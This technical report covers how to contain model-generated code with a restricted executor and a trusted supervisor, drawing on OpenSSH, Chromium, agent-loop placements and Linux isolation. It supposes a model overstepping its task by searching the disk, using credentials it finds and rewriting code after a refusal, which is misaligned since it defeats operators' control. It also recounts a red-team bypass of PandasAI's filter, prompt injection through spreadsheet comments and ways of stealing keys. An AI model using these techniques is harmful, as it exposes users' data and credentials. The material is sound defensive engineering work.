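# Running model-generated code in two processes: what the executor and the supervisor should each hold

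## Why run model-generated code in a separate process?

Model-generated code is code that a language model writes during a task and a system runs without human review. Assistants that analyse data or repair software depend on it. The model writes a short program, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output to the model. The code may contain mistakes, and an attacker may have influenced it, so a common design uses two processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. The executor runs the code under restrictions. The supervisor, which the operator trusts, starts the executor, limits it and acts on its behalf.

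An analyst might upload a spreadsheet of last year's orders to an internal web application and ask which regions missed their targets. The application sends the question and some of the data to a model, which returns a Python script for the application to run. In the simplest arrangement, the script runs as an ordinary child process, which on Linux inherits nearly everything its parent has. This includes a copy of the parent's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. One of these is the provider credential, the key used to authorise and bill the application's calls to the model provider. Because the script runs under the same user account, it can also read and change every file that the application can, and it can connect to any machine that the application can reach. Some applications instead run the script inside their own interpreter, where it shares their memory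 as well. To answer the analyst's question, the script only needs to read the spreadsheet and print a table.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined an internal analytics tool. The tool relied on PandasAI, a third-party library that turns plain-language questions into Python. PandasAI filtered the generated code for dangerous operations and then ran it in the application's own environment. The team got past the filter because code that used only approved libraries could reach others through them. In November 2024 the maintainers confirmed that their first fixes stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated, but five days later NVIDIA sent them another that still worked. The maintainers also added a check in which a language model judges whether the code is safe, and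 an extension that runs the code in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. NVIDIA considers filters and model-based checks useful extra layers, but treats only the container as a boundary.

The executor is the restricted process, container or virtual machine that runs the analyst's forty-line script, and the sandbox is the set of enforced restrictions around it. The supervisor is the trusted process that starts the executor, sets its limits, serves its permitted requests and reports its outcome. The agent loop, which many sources call the harness, is the program that calls the model, reads the requested actions from its output and dispatches them. Here it sent the analyst's question to the model and got the script back. If the script also needs exchange rates from a paid service, a broker holds the key to that service and uses it on the executor's behalf.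 The broker can be part of the supervisor or separate from it. The script sends the broker a list of currencies, and the broker calls the service and returns the rates without exposing the key.

### The threat model

A threat model states what may go wrong, who or what may cause it, and which parts of the system the designers rely on. A threat model for model-generated code should cover four causes.

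Model-generated code can do damage by mistake, even when no attacker is involved. A script meant to clear its own temporary files may delete the directory above them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for code that AI agents run, lists both this kind of unintended deletion and the theft of a login key as risks to a developer's machine.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model takes as an instruction. In the analyst's spreadsheet, it might be in a comment column that customers fill in. The model receives the analyst's question and the customers' comments together as text, and if it follows a comment, it writes a script that does what that customer wanted. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this the primary threat for coding agents and says it usually arrives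 through code repositories, proposed changes to them, their version histories, and the instruction files that agents read. In the PandasAI case, the hostile text could come from the person typing the question, so a service with many users must treat them as possible attackers too.

A sandbox limits what model-generated code can reach, but it does not stop the model from following instructions in untrusted content. Wang and Zheng explain that the danger arises when private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside come together, and that confining one process cannot separate them because a legitimate step often needs all three. They propose splitting a task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access.

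The forty lines may also import a malicious package from a public registry, and the package's code then runs with all the rights of the script, although neither the analyst nor the model wrote it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four weaknesses that recurred over six months of AI agent assessments: no access control, tools that permit arbitrary code execution, no control over egress (network traffic that leaves the executor), and secrets in plain text. Instructions in the prompt and a second model acting as judge routinely failed as defenses, and installing malicious packages was one way around them.

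The fourth cause is a model that acts outside its task without any outsider's involvement. To find a better answer, the model might write code that searches the disk for other data or uses a credential it comes across. Unlike a mistake, such code does exactly what its text describes, and if the supervisor refuses one attempt, the model can write another that takes the refusal into account. It is hard, and often impossible, to tell from a script's text which of these four causes produced it, but the supervisor doesn't have to, because the same limits apply to all code in the executor.

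Wang and Zheng still have to trust the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), the supervisor, and the agent runtime that embeds the sandbox. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, and side channels, which are leaks through timing and similar traces. An operator who runs code for strangers may not be able to accept all of these gaps. Trusting the agent runtime means trusting its program, which people wrote and can review. The model's output passes through that program as data and deserves no more trust than the spreadsheet.

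Designers treat the executor as hostile from its first instruction because even the first line of generated code may be harmful. Harmful behaviour can also begin later without any observable sign, and a script can read a key and send it away in a fraction of a second. The limits must therefore be in force before any generated code runs. In Sandlock, the new process waits to load the program until its parent signals that the supervisor is attached. The same assumption applies to what the executor returns, because a hostile executor can forge its output and error messages as easily as its requests.

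An operating-system sandbox can stop attacks that get past checks made beforehand. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested an architecture that divides an agent's work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent executed its actions directly, 30.8% with the new architecture but no sandbox, and 7.7% once the sandbox was added. These results come from a single-author preprint. A second run against the real implementation gave almost the same total, 7.6% of 66 attacks, but disagreed with the first on many individual cases. The false-denial rate, 11.1%, is also high enough for users to notice.

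### Least privilege and the OpenSSH monitor

Separating the two processes applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

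Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access by default and require a reason for each permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a rule meant to grant access gets noticed because a legitimate user is refused and complains, while a mistake in a rule meant to forbid access lets the access through, perhaps without anyone noticing. This argument favors an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or operations, over a list of known dangers such as the PandasAI filter.

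Even under least privilege, many programs need a powerful right only for a moment but hold it for as long as they run, so an attacker who takes over the program also gains the right. Privilege separation addresses this by splitting the program in two. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) give the standard example in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, where they rebuilt the server of OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol for logging in to remote machines. The original server needed superuser rights throughout each connection to prove its identity with a private key, check passwords, open terminals and start processes for the user who logged in. On Unix, these rights override almost every restriction, so an exploitable error anywhere in that code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

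In the new design, each connection gets a privileged process, the monitor, which immediately creates an unprivileged child. The child moves into an empty directory where it cannot create files, and switches to a user ID that nothing else uses. It then handles all the network traffic, which is the part an attacker can reach. It sends the monitor a short message with a length and a request number whenever it needs a privileged operation. The monitor checks the request, carries it out if the rules permit it at that point, and returns the result, which may be a signature but never the signing key.

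The rules form a table of permitted requests, and the table changes as the connection advances.

| Phase of the connection | Rights of the child | Requests the monitor serves |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | None, and no access to files | Parameters for the exchange, once; a signature on the exchange, once |
| After key exchange | None, and no access to files | Whether a user name is valid |
| After the user name check | None, and no access to files | Checks of a password, a public key or another proof of identity |
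| After login | Those of the logged-in user | Parameters and a signature for new keys; opening and closing a terminal |

If the child sends a request that the table does not permit at that moment, the monitor terminates without checking why. Since every connection has its own monitor, an attacker who tries this loses only their own connection.

Provos and colleagues found that about 32% of the code still ran with privilege, counting third-party libraries, and about 25% of OpenSSH's own code did. Nearly half of the privileged lines came from the cryptographic library OpenSSL, because a monitor that keeps the key must also contain the code that uses it. From the overall share, they estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra rights. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Splitting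 the program required changing 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000 new ones, and it caused no significant loss of speed.

The paper also examines five earlier flaws, which are better evidence because nobody chose them to suit the design. Three of them, in the network packet code, the zlib compression library and an authentication method, could have given superuser rights to a remote attacker who had not logged in. With the split, that attacker would have controlled only a process with no privileges and an empty directory. The other two, in the code for forwarding channels and for passing Kerberos login tickets, let a logged-in user become superuser. With the split, that user would have kept only ordinary rights. The zlib flaw is the closest to the present problem, because no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it.

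With the split in place, a compromised child process could still connect to other machines on the local network, exploit any trust based on the server's address, and use up processor time. Provos and colleagues pointed to separate operating-system enforcement for network access and limits on the child's resource use, both of which an executor needs from the start.

OpenSSH's maintainers have continued to tighten the separation between its processes. In release 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the user authentication code into a separate program, so the code most exposed to strangers shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection. In release 10.5 (August 2026), OpenSSH limited each server key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its keys.

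A privileged process improves security only if it refuses unsafe requests. Kilpatrick (2003), in *Privman*, turned the same split into a library for other programs and warned that a privileged server that grants every request would provide only an "illusion of security", since an attacker could send it requests too. Security therefore depends on the policy, and Kilpatrick admitted that a correct and minimal policy is difficult to write. He first planned one privileged server for the whole machine, but gave that up because standard Unix offered no practical way to verify which process had sent a request. A parent process can identify the child it created, so it helps if the supervisor starts the executor itself and gives it a private channel. The privileged code also needs testing, since Jing's benchmark exposed four defects in the implementation that design review had missed.

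### Chromium's broker and target

The problem is harder for web browsers because they process pages from anyone. *Sandbox*, the design document for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, describes two kinds of process on Windows. A target runs code that needs to be confined, such as the code that draws web pages. The broker, which is the main browser process, sets each target's policy, starts the target, and performs permitted actions for it. The broker corresponds to the supervisor in this report, and its duties go well beyond using credentials.

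When code in a target calls a Windows function that the sandbox would block, a small layer in the target can forward the call to the broker. The broker checks the call against the policy, then makes it unchanged, makes it with different parameters, or refuses it. The broker must set the policy before the target starts and cannot change it while the target runs. The target also holds a copy of the policy and checks it before forwarding a call, to avoid unnecessary messages. Chromium's developers treat this check only as a way to save time, not as a security measure, because it runs in the target's memory and an attacker who controls the target can skip it.

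A wrapper inside the executor can reject a forbidden file path without sending a message to the supervisor, and it can give the script a clear error. The supervisor still has to make the same check on every request it receives.

The supervisor also cannot trust the information in a request about who sent it. Chromium's guidance on messages between processes compares the browser process to an operating-system kernel and the messages to system calls, the requests ordinary programs make to a kernel they cannot alter. Its developers assume that an attacker who controls a page-drawing process will forge such messages. According to Chromium's notes on compromised processes, the browser process therefore relies on facts it has established itself, such as which website it assigned to the sender. A supervisor can likewise identify the analyst by the channel on which it started the run, and ignore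 any user name in the message.

A browser can be more lenient than an executor about when a process gives up its rights. A target starts with nearly the rights of an ordinary program, because Windows needs many resources to load it, and then gives them up through a call that it cannot reverse. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* tells developers to make that call as early as possible, and always before the process touches untrusted data, because malware can use any file or other system resource still open when the call is made. This is safe in the browser because its own developers wrote the code that runs first. An executor has to give up its rights after the Python interpreter starts and before it reads the first line of generated code.

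### Code that nobody knows in advance

OpenSSH's monitor guards against bugs in code that OpenSSH's own developers wrote. They know which requests a healthy child process sends, how often and in what order, so they can keep the table of permitted requests short. They also know that a healthy child never sends a forbidden request, so the monitor can respond to one by ending the connection without disrupting honest users. Chromium's developers likewise advise others to sandbox only code that they fully control or fully understand, since unfamiliar code may need temporary files or dialog boxes that nobody thought to permit.

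Model-generated code never meets that condition. Wang and Zheng write that agent behaviour is "generated, not known in advance", and the right limits may depend on what the agent has just decided to do. For example, installing a package needs the network, but running the tests afterwards does not. The supervisor has to base its allowlist on the task, because the program does not exist yet. The analyst's question justifies one readable file and one place for output, whatever the forty lines contain.

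A refused request is also weaker evidence of an attack than it is in OpenSSH. Much ordinary Python looks for a settings file in the home directory, and the script may be doing the same. A supervisor that ended every run after a refused request would stop a good deal of legitimate work, so it will often do better to refuse the request, let the script continue and report the refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder's term "confinement" fits this situation more closely than "privilege separation" does. They defined it as letting a "borrowed program" have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release the information, and the definition does not require the borrower to know how the program works.

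## Should the agent loop run inside or outside the sandbox?

OpenSSH and Chromium separate code that holds privileges from code that handles untrusted input. The agent loop doesn't fit either category well, because people wrote its code but its next step depends on a model that may have just read a customer's comment in the analyst's spreadsheet. Some developers therefore run the loop alongside the operator's trusted services, while others run it in the sandbox with the generated code.

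### Three placements

In the diagrams below, each pair of square brackets encloses one environment, such as a laptop, a container or a virtual machine. Anything running in an environment can reach everything else in it.

The simplest placement has one environment for everything.

```
[ agent loop + keys + generated code + files ]  <-->  model provider
```

The loop sends the analyst's question to the model, runs the returned script as a child process, and sends the printed table back to the model. No enforced boundary separates the script from the loop. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes this arrangement as today's default. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor ship with sandboxes, but these are often off. The loop may ask the user to confirm an action, but nothing limits the action once it starts.

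Agents that people install on their own computers usually work this way. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of such programs, chiefly OpenClaw. Separate parts of the program build the prompt, parse the model's reply, choose a tool, load add-ons and check permissions, but all run with the full rights of the user who started the agent. The permission check is therefore no better protected than the code it is supposed to restrict, and a fault in any part can expose the user's whole account.

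In the second placement, the loop and the generated code share a sandbox. A proxy, which is a program that forwards traffic and can check or change it, runs outside the sandbox.

```
[ agent loop + generated code + files ]  <-->  proxy with keys  <-->  model provider
```

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* is a guide for developers who use Claude Code or the Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the same loop. The loop runs inside the isolation boundary in every configuration the guide covers, from a light operating-system sandbox to a full virtual machine. In one configuration, the loop runs in a container whose only network connection is a local socket to the proxy. The loop sends the analyst's question through the socket without a key. The proxy checks the destination, adds the provider credential and forwards the request. The script comes back the same way, and the loop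 runs it inside the container, which holds the spreadsheet but no key. The script can still send its own requests through the proxy.

The third placement puts a boundary between the loop and the script.

```
model provider  <-->  [ agent loop + keys ]  <-->  [ generated code + files ]
```

In this placement, the loop runs on the operator's servers and calls the model from there. When the model returns the script, the loop sends it to the executor, which runs it where the spreadsheet is stored and returns the printed table. The loop is therefore on the supervisor's side. In the second placement, it is part of the executor, and the supervisor consists of the proxy and whatever program started the container.

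### How Anthropic moved the loop out of the container

Anthropic has used more than one of these placements. *Scaling Managed Agents* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes how the company rebuilt Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. The first version kept the loop, the generated code and the session (the log of everything that has happened in a task) in a single container. The loop could edit files with direct system calls, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

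When a container failed, its session was lost. Anthropic compares each container to a "pet", a server-management term for a machine that somebody has to nurse because it can't be replaced, unlike interchangeable "cattle". Engineers could monitor the container only through a stream of events, in which a bug in the loop, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held a user's data, so in practice they could not debug it.

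The loop was also designed on the assumption that everything it worked on was in the same container. A customer who wanted the agent to use resources in a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the loop themselves. The credentials were in the container too, so an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got the model to read its own environment. An attacker who got the tokens could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered tokens with narrower rights an obvious remedy, but one that depends on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited token, which might stop being true as models improve.

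The engineers moved the loop out of the container and stored the session log outside both. The components now communicate through a few calls.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a command or another tool and returns a string |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new container from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new loop for an existing session |
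| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new loop the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Returns a chosen stretch of the log |

If the container dies while the analyst's script is running, the loop receives a tool-call error and passes it to the model. If the model decides to retry, `provision` sets up another container and `execute` runs the script there. If the loop dies instead, `wake` starts a new one, which reads the log and continues from the last event. Rebuilding a container from a standard recipe does not restore files that existed only in the dead one, so the service also needs saved copies of the workspace. Anthropic says in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) that it saves a container's state when a session goes idle.

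The new interfaces also make the loop easier to change. Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They added resets to the loop to prevent this. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have the problem, so the resets were no longer needed. With the loop behind a fixed interface, the engineers can remove such code without changing the executor. They can also connect one loop to several executors, which they had not attempted at first because earlier models could not keep track of more than one environment.

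### Why the first token arrives sooner

Time to first token is the wait between a session accepting work and the start of the model's response. Anthropic reports that after the change it fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile.

The fall comes from calling the model without first waiting for a container. In the old design, the loop ran inside the container, so every session had to copy the code repository, start its processes and fetch waiting events from Anthropic's servers before it could call the model, even if the user's request needed no code. In the new design, the loop runs outside the container. It reads the log and calls the model straight away, and a container starts only if the model requests one.

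The slowest sessions could gain the most from removing setup. In a hypothetical session where setup takes six seconds and the model's first token takes another four, removing setup cuts the wait from ten seconds to four, or by 60%. If a large repository stretches setup to 45 seconds, the same change cuts the wait from 49 seconds to four, or by about 92%.

Anthropic says in its June post that these percentages come from its own testing. It does not give absolute times, the number of sessions or the share of sessions that ran without a container, so an operator cannot tell how well the percentages would apply to a different workload. An internal tool that runs a script for every question would gain less than a chat service that seldom runs code.

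The measure also stops at the first token, so a session that needs a container may still have to wait for it later. In the April post, a container starts when the model calls for it, while in the June post, the environment starts in parallel with the model's reasoning, and sessions that never use a tool skip it. Both methods remove the setup from the wait for the first token. An operator who keeps the loop inside the sandbox could also shorten that wait by keeping started containers in reserve, but would pay for them while they sat idle.

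But running the loop outside the sandbox adds a small delay to every command. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* gives a figure of roughly 10 milliseconds per tool call within one data centre. Rivet makes software for running loops outside sandboxes and provides no measurements to support the figure, but even if the delay were several times longer, a task with two hundred commands would lose only a matter of seconds.

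### Loops and executors in different hands

OpenAI adopted the same separation in the same month. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes an update to OpenAI's library for building agents, in which the loop runs in the developer's application and sends commands to a sandbox that the developer chooses. OpenAI's reasons are security, because generated code runs where there are no credentials; durability, because a task survives the loss of its container; and scale, because one task can use many sandboxes or none. The library keeps the loop's state outside the container and recovers a task by filling a new container from a snapshot, a saved copy of the workspace.

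OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation assigns approvals, billing, audit logs and recovery to the loop's side, and files, commands and installed packages to the sandbox. OpenAI calls a loop inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes, but warns that it puts the orchestration and the model's commands within the same boundary. Moving the loop outside the sandbox does not guarantee a strong boundary either. The library can run the same agent against a temporary workspace on the developer's computer, a Docker container or a hosted sandbox, and how well the loop is protected depends on which of these the developer chooses.

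Anthropic went further on May 19, 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026), when it announced that different organisations could run the loop and the executor. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic still runs the loop, while the customer runs the executor on its own machines or rents one from a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the customer runs a worker, a process that collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic. The worker claims the analyst's session, the model generates a command to run the script, and the worker runs it locally and posts the table back. The worker makes only outbound connections, so the customer does not have to open its network to incoming ones.

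This arrangement keeps less data inside the customer's perimeter than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic wrote there that files and repositories do not leave the perimeter, but it also explains that tool inputs and outputs still go to its servers because the model has to read them. If the analyst's script prints every order, every order goes to Anthropic. A company with data that must stay inside has to control what its scripts return as well as where they run.

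The customer also handles part of the security. Under the *Security model* for these sandboxes, Anthropic protects the sessions and the queue but does not inspect the customer's sandbox image, and the customer has to restrict outbound network traffic. In the simplest set-up, the worker runs commands directly on its own host, and Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off that machine because those commands could read it. In an earlier edition of the guide, Anthropic recommended a fresh sandbox for each session for customers who needed stronger isolation.

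OpenAI's library had already separated the agent loop from the executor in April, though it left the developer to run the loop. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* nevertheless presented the split between Anthropic's loop and the customer's executor as something OpenAI's approach lacked. On September 10, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta in which OpenAI hosts the loop of Codex, its coding agent, and the customer chooses where commands run. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a customer-run executor that connects outward to receive commands, much as Anthropic's worker does. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, a session can also run without an environment, in which case the agent has no built-in shell or workspace and works through external tools.

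Anthropic now lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, in addition to offering self-hosted sandboxes, which are still in beta. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a similar option for Claude Code, available to Team and Enterprise customers. The content of those sessions still goes to Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*.

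### The case for keeping the loop inside

A loop inside the sandbox is much easier to build. Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* argues for the opposite layout but acknowledges that an inside loop needs only one container, one set of processes and one file system, which all start and end together. Developers can use an existing loop such as Claude Code unchanged. The agent's notes and reusable instructions, which are usually files, are where the loop expects them. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, cites as benefits that this layout mirrors local development and couples the agent closely to its environment.

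For one developer on one machine, these advantages may be enough to justify running the loop inside the sandbox. The files belong to the person who gave the task, no other user's session is at risk, and the developer can start again if the container fails. A proxy outside the sandbox can also keep valuable keys out of it. Anthropic's guide similarly distinguishes the needs of a developer on a laptop from those of a company that processes many customers' data.

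Luzzardi's company, Mendral, chose to run the loop outside the sandbox because dozens of engineers in one organisation share its agent, and so had to solve three problems. The first was keeping the loop running. A session can last for hours, and a loop held in a server's memory is lost whenever the company installs a new version. Mendral runs each turn as a step in Inngest, a service that records completed steps so that the loop can resume after a restart. Rivet objects that such workflow engines suit only loops that end, because they rebuild their state by replaying an ever longer history. It recommends its own long-lived processes instead. Mendral's system shows that a workflow engine can keep a loop running, at least for sessions that last some hours.

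Mendral suspends the sandbox between commands and relies on its provider, Blaxel, to resume it in 25 milliseconds. A cold start takes seconds, which is too long in the middle of a conversation.

Files caused the most lasting trouble. The sandbox is disposable, so notes stored there would vanish with it, and two engineers' sessions would hold different copies. Mendral moved notes and shared instructions into a database but kept the ordinary file tools, since Luzzardi suspects that models are trained on similar ones. The loop routes each request to the sandbox or the database according to its path. Shell commands bypass this routing, so a search run in the sandbox covers only the files actually stored there. Mendral tells the model not to search that way and scans commands for the affected paths, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is fully reliable. New features in Claude Code also tend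 to be designed for local files, so Mendral has to adapt each one.

Many participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Ubl and Arora wrote for Vercel, which sells sandboxes, and their article recommends Vercel's own product. Chase wrote for LangChain, and people from the sandbox providers E2B and Runloop reviewed the piece. LangChain's *The 6 Best AI Agent Sandboxes for Isolated Code Execution* discloses that LangChain built one of the products it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI offer hosted loops and sandboxes. Mendral buys its sandboxes, so Luzzardi's list of drawbacks is more persuasive than a seller's would be, though Luzzardi is also defending a design that Mendral has already built.

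### What a shared sandbox leaves exposed

The main security objection to running the loop inside the sandbox is that the generated code can attack it. Ubl and Arora point out that a sandbox around both protects the outside world but does not protect the loop from the code. The code can steal any keys the loop holds. Moving the keys to a proxy stops the code from copying them, but the code can still use them through the proxy while it runs. The analyst's script could, for example, make model calls that the operator pays for.

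The same exposure affects everything else the loop does. A script that exhausts the container's memory can crash the loop that should have retried it and destroy any record of the failure. Rivet adds that the agent can alter an audit log written inside the sandbox and can probably work around permissions enforced there. Both problems apply to any process that shares the executor's rights, and a proxy for keys fixes neither.

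### Does an outside loop need limits too?

Moving the loop outside the sandbox protects it from generated code, but the model that directs it still reads untrusted text. An instruction injected into that text may work without a script if it can get the model to misuse one of the loop's own tools. Anthropic starts from this concern in the guide that puts the loop inside the sandbox. With the whole agent inside, network limits can stop customer data from reaching an unapproved server, whichever tool is used to send it.

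Rivet replies that an outside loop is safe because it runs nothing locally and only sends commands to the sandbox. This is true of the three tools in Rivet's example, which run a command, read a file and write a file. But Rivet also advises developers to give the loop tools that can reach private databases and internal services, and those tools run outside the sandbox with the loop's permissions.

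The reply also depends on the loop's own code being sound. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about faults in OpenClaw's source code. They explain how such faults can defeat protections that work correctly on their own. For example, a sandbox doesn't help if the code that dispatches a command resolves the command's path outside the sandbox, nor does a permission check if an add-on's setup code runs before it. OpenClaw is a local agent with unusually wide access, so the number of advisories is weak evidence about a small loop on a server, though that loop also has to parse the model's replies and dispatch commands.

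Ordinary code scanners would miss most of these faults. On 217 advisories that Zhang and colleagues had held out for testing, two standard sets of scanning rules detected 21.7% and 13.8%. Rules written for agents raised detection to 66.8% and 75.1%, but in live code they also produced many false alarms that people had to sort through.

An agent loop handles text that strangers may have written, so it should have few privileges even on the trusted side of the boundary. OpenSSH restricts its network-facing process in the same way. Ubl and Arora's design allows this because the loop and the generated code can each run in a separate virtual machine or sandbox. In Managed Agents, the loop never receives the credentials for outside services, and a separate proxy uses them on its behalf.

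The loop's tools can be narrow too. For an agent that supports one customer, Ubl and Arora recommend a tool that can read only that customer's data, because if the model supplied the customer number, an injected instruction could change it. In the analyst's case, the supervisor would tie the file tool to the uploaded spreadsheet when the session starts, so the model could not name another file.

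## What stops the executor from taking what it was not given?

A file tool tied to one spreadsheet limits what the model can request through the agent loop. The analyst's script can bypass the loop by requesting a file directly from the operating system. Whether it gets the file depends on what its process inherited and what restrictions the supervisor set before the script started.

### What a child process inherits

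Linux creates a child process by copying its parent, so an ordinary child inherits the parent's memory, open files and current directory, as well as its environment variables and user account. The child usually then loads a new program, which replaces the copied memory but leaves most of the rest. If a supervisor instead runs the generated code directly in the copy, that code can read anything the supervisor had in memory, including keys.

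The child inherits open files as descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to files and connections it has opened. Linux checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at every read, so a descriptor for the application's customer database works in the child even if the child could never have opened the database. Programs can mark a descriptor so that the kernel closes it when a new program loads. Since version 3.4, Python by default marks the descriptors it creates, but a database library written in C may leave its own unmarked.

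Clearing the executor's environment leaves the supervisor's unchanged. Linux shows the starting environment of every process as a file under `/proc`, a directory where the kernel reports on running processes. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), this file does not change when a program later edits its variables. A supervisor that reads the provider credential from its environment and then deletes the variable may therefore still expose the credential in that file.

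Another process can read that file if it passes one of the kernel's access checks for ptrace, the debugging interface through which one process can examine and change another's memory (Linux man-pages, *ptrace(2)*). By default, programs that run under the same user account can inspect one another this way. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes this default as a weakness, since an attacker who takes over one program can extract credentials from the others.

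Yama is a kernel module that can restrict which processes may attach to others. At setting 1, a process can normally attach only to its own descendants, so the supervisor can still inspect the executor, but the executor cannot attach to the supervisor. Setting 2 reserves attaching for privileged processes, and setting 3 forbids it altogether. These settings restrict only attaching, and the environment file requires only permission to read, so Yama does not make it safe to leave a key in the supervisor's environment. A process can also protect itself by changing its "dumpable" attribute, after which its `/proc` files belong to the superuser, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)*. The program ssh-agent, which keeps SSH keys in memory, changes this attribute.

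### A clean start, step by step

The supervisor can prevent these leaks by preparing the child in a fixed order before any generated code runs.

```
SUPERVISOR                    CHILD
create the child       -->    1. prepare a short, fixed environment
                              2. close inherited descriptors
                              3. switch to the executor's own user
                              4. apply the restrictions
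5. attach              <--       wait
allow the start        -->    6. load Python and run the script
```

The executor's environment contains only what the script needs, such as a search path for programs and a language setting. Building it from nothing is safer than deleting known secrets from a copy, because a list of deletions must be updated whenever the application gains another key. The executor keeps its file descriptors for input, output and errors, plus any private channel to the supervisor, and closes the rest.

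The child changes its user ID before it applies the restrictions, because the change requires privileges that the restrictions should remove. Each executor needs a user ID that nothing else uses, like the one OpenSSH's monitor gives its child, because two runs under the same ID might inspect each other. In the fourth step, the child restricts itself through kernel interfaces that don't let it undo the restrictions. It installs the system-call filter last, because the filter may block calls that the earlier steps need.

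If some of the script's requests will need the supervisor's decision during the run, the supervisor then attaches. The child waits for this so that the supervisor is ready before the first such request. Loading Python in the final step also discards the memory copied from the parent.

If any of these steps fails, the run should end. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, for example, does not start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12, because it would have to run with weaker restrictions. Sandlock works without superuser rights, so it cannot rely on a separate user account to keep the script from accessing the supervisor's memory and `/proc` files. Its other restrictions have to prevent that access.

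### What each mechanism restricts and leaves shared

Restrictions inside the interpreter are the weakest choice. An application can remove Python's function for opening files or reject scripts that import certain modules, but the script still has the interpreter's memory access and operating-system permissions. PandasAI's filter failed for this reason. In Jing's September 2026 benchmark, the operating-system sandbox stopped most of the attacks that earlier checks had let through.

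WebAssembly is an instruction format that browsers and standalone runtimes can execute. A WebAssembly module can address only its own block of memory, and it can reach files or the network only through functions that the host program gives it. The module usually runs in the same process as its host, so a bug in the runtime can expose the host's memory. Python and packages with compiled parts, such as pandas, need WebAssembly builds to run this way.

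Linux namespaces give a container its own view of files, processes and the network, but every system call still goes to the host's kernel. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines faster, points out that one kernel vulnerability can therefore compromise every tenant on the same server.

How much a container restricts depends on its configuration. The hardened example in Anthropic's deployment guide runs as an ordinary user, drops all of Linux's special privileges and prevents the process from gaining new ones. It has a read-only root file system and no external network, and it can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. A filter also limits which system calls it can make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, and Anthropic recommends a custom one for tighter control.

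The kernel offers two further mechanisms that do not require a container. Landlock lets a process limit which directories it can read or write, which TCP ports it can use and which outside processes it can signal. It does not cover UDP, which most DNS lookups use, and it restricts connections only by port, so a rule that permits port 443 allows connections to that port on any host.

A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process may make. It can check a call's number and argument values, but if an argument is a pointer, it cannot read the data in memory that the pointer refers to. Because `connect`, the call that opens a network connection, receives its address through a pointer, the filter can block the call entirely but not only for particular addresses. With both Landlock and seccomp, the executor still runs on the host's kernel, so isolation depends on the kernel handling each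 permitted call correctly.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the executor and the host's. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes the two parts that serve each container. One, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and carries out much of Linux's work itself, while the other, the Gofer, handles files for it. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the Sentry before getting at the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. Files can remain shared, because gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of those stored on the host.

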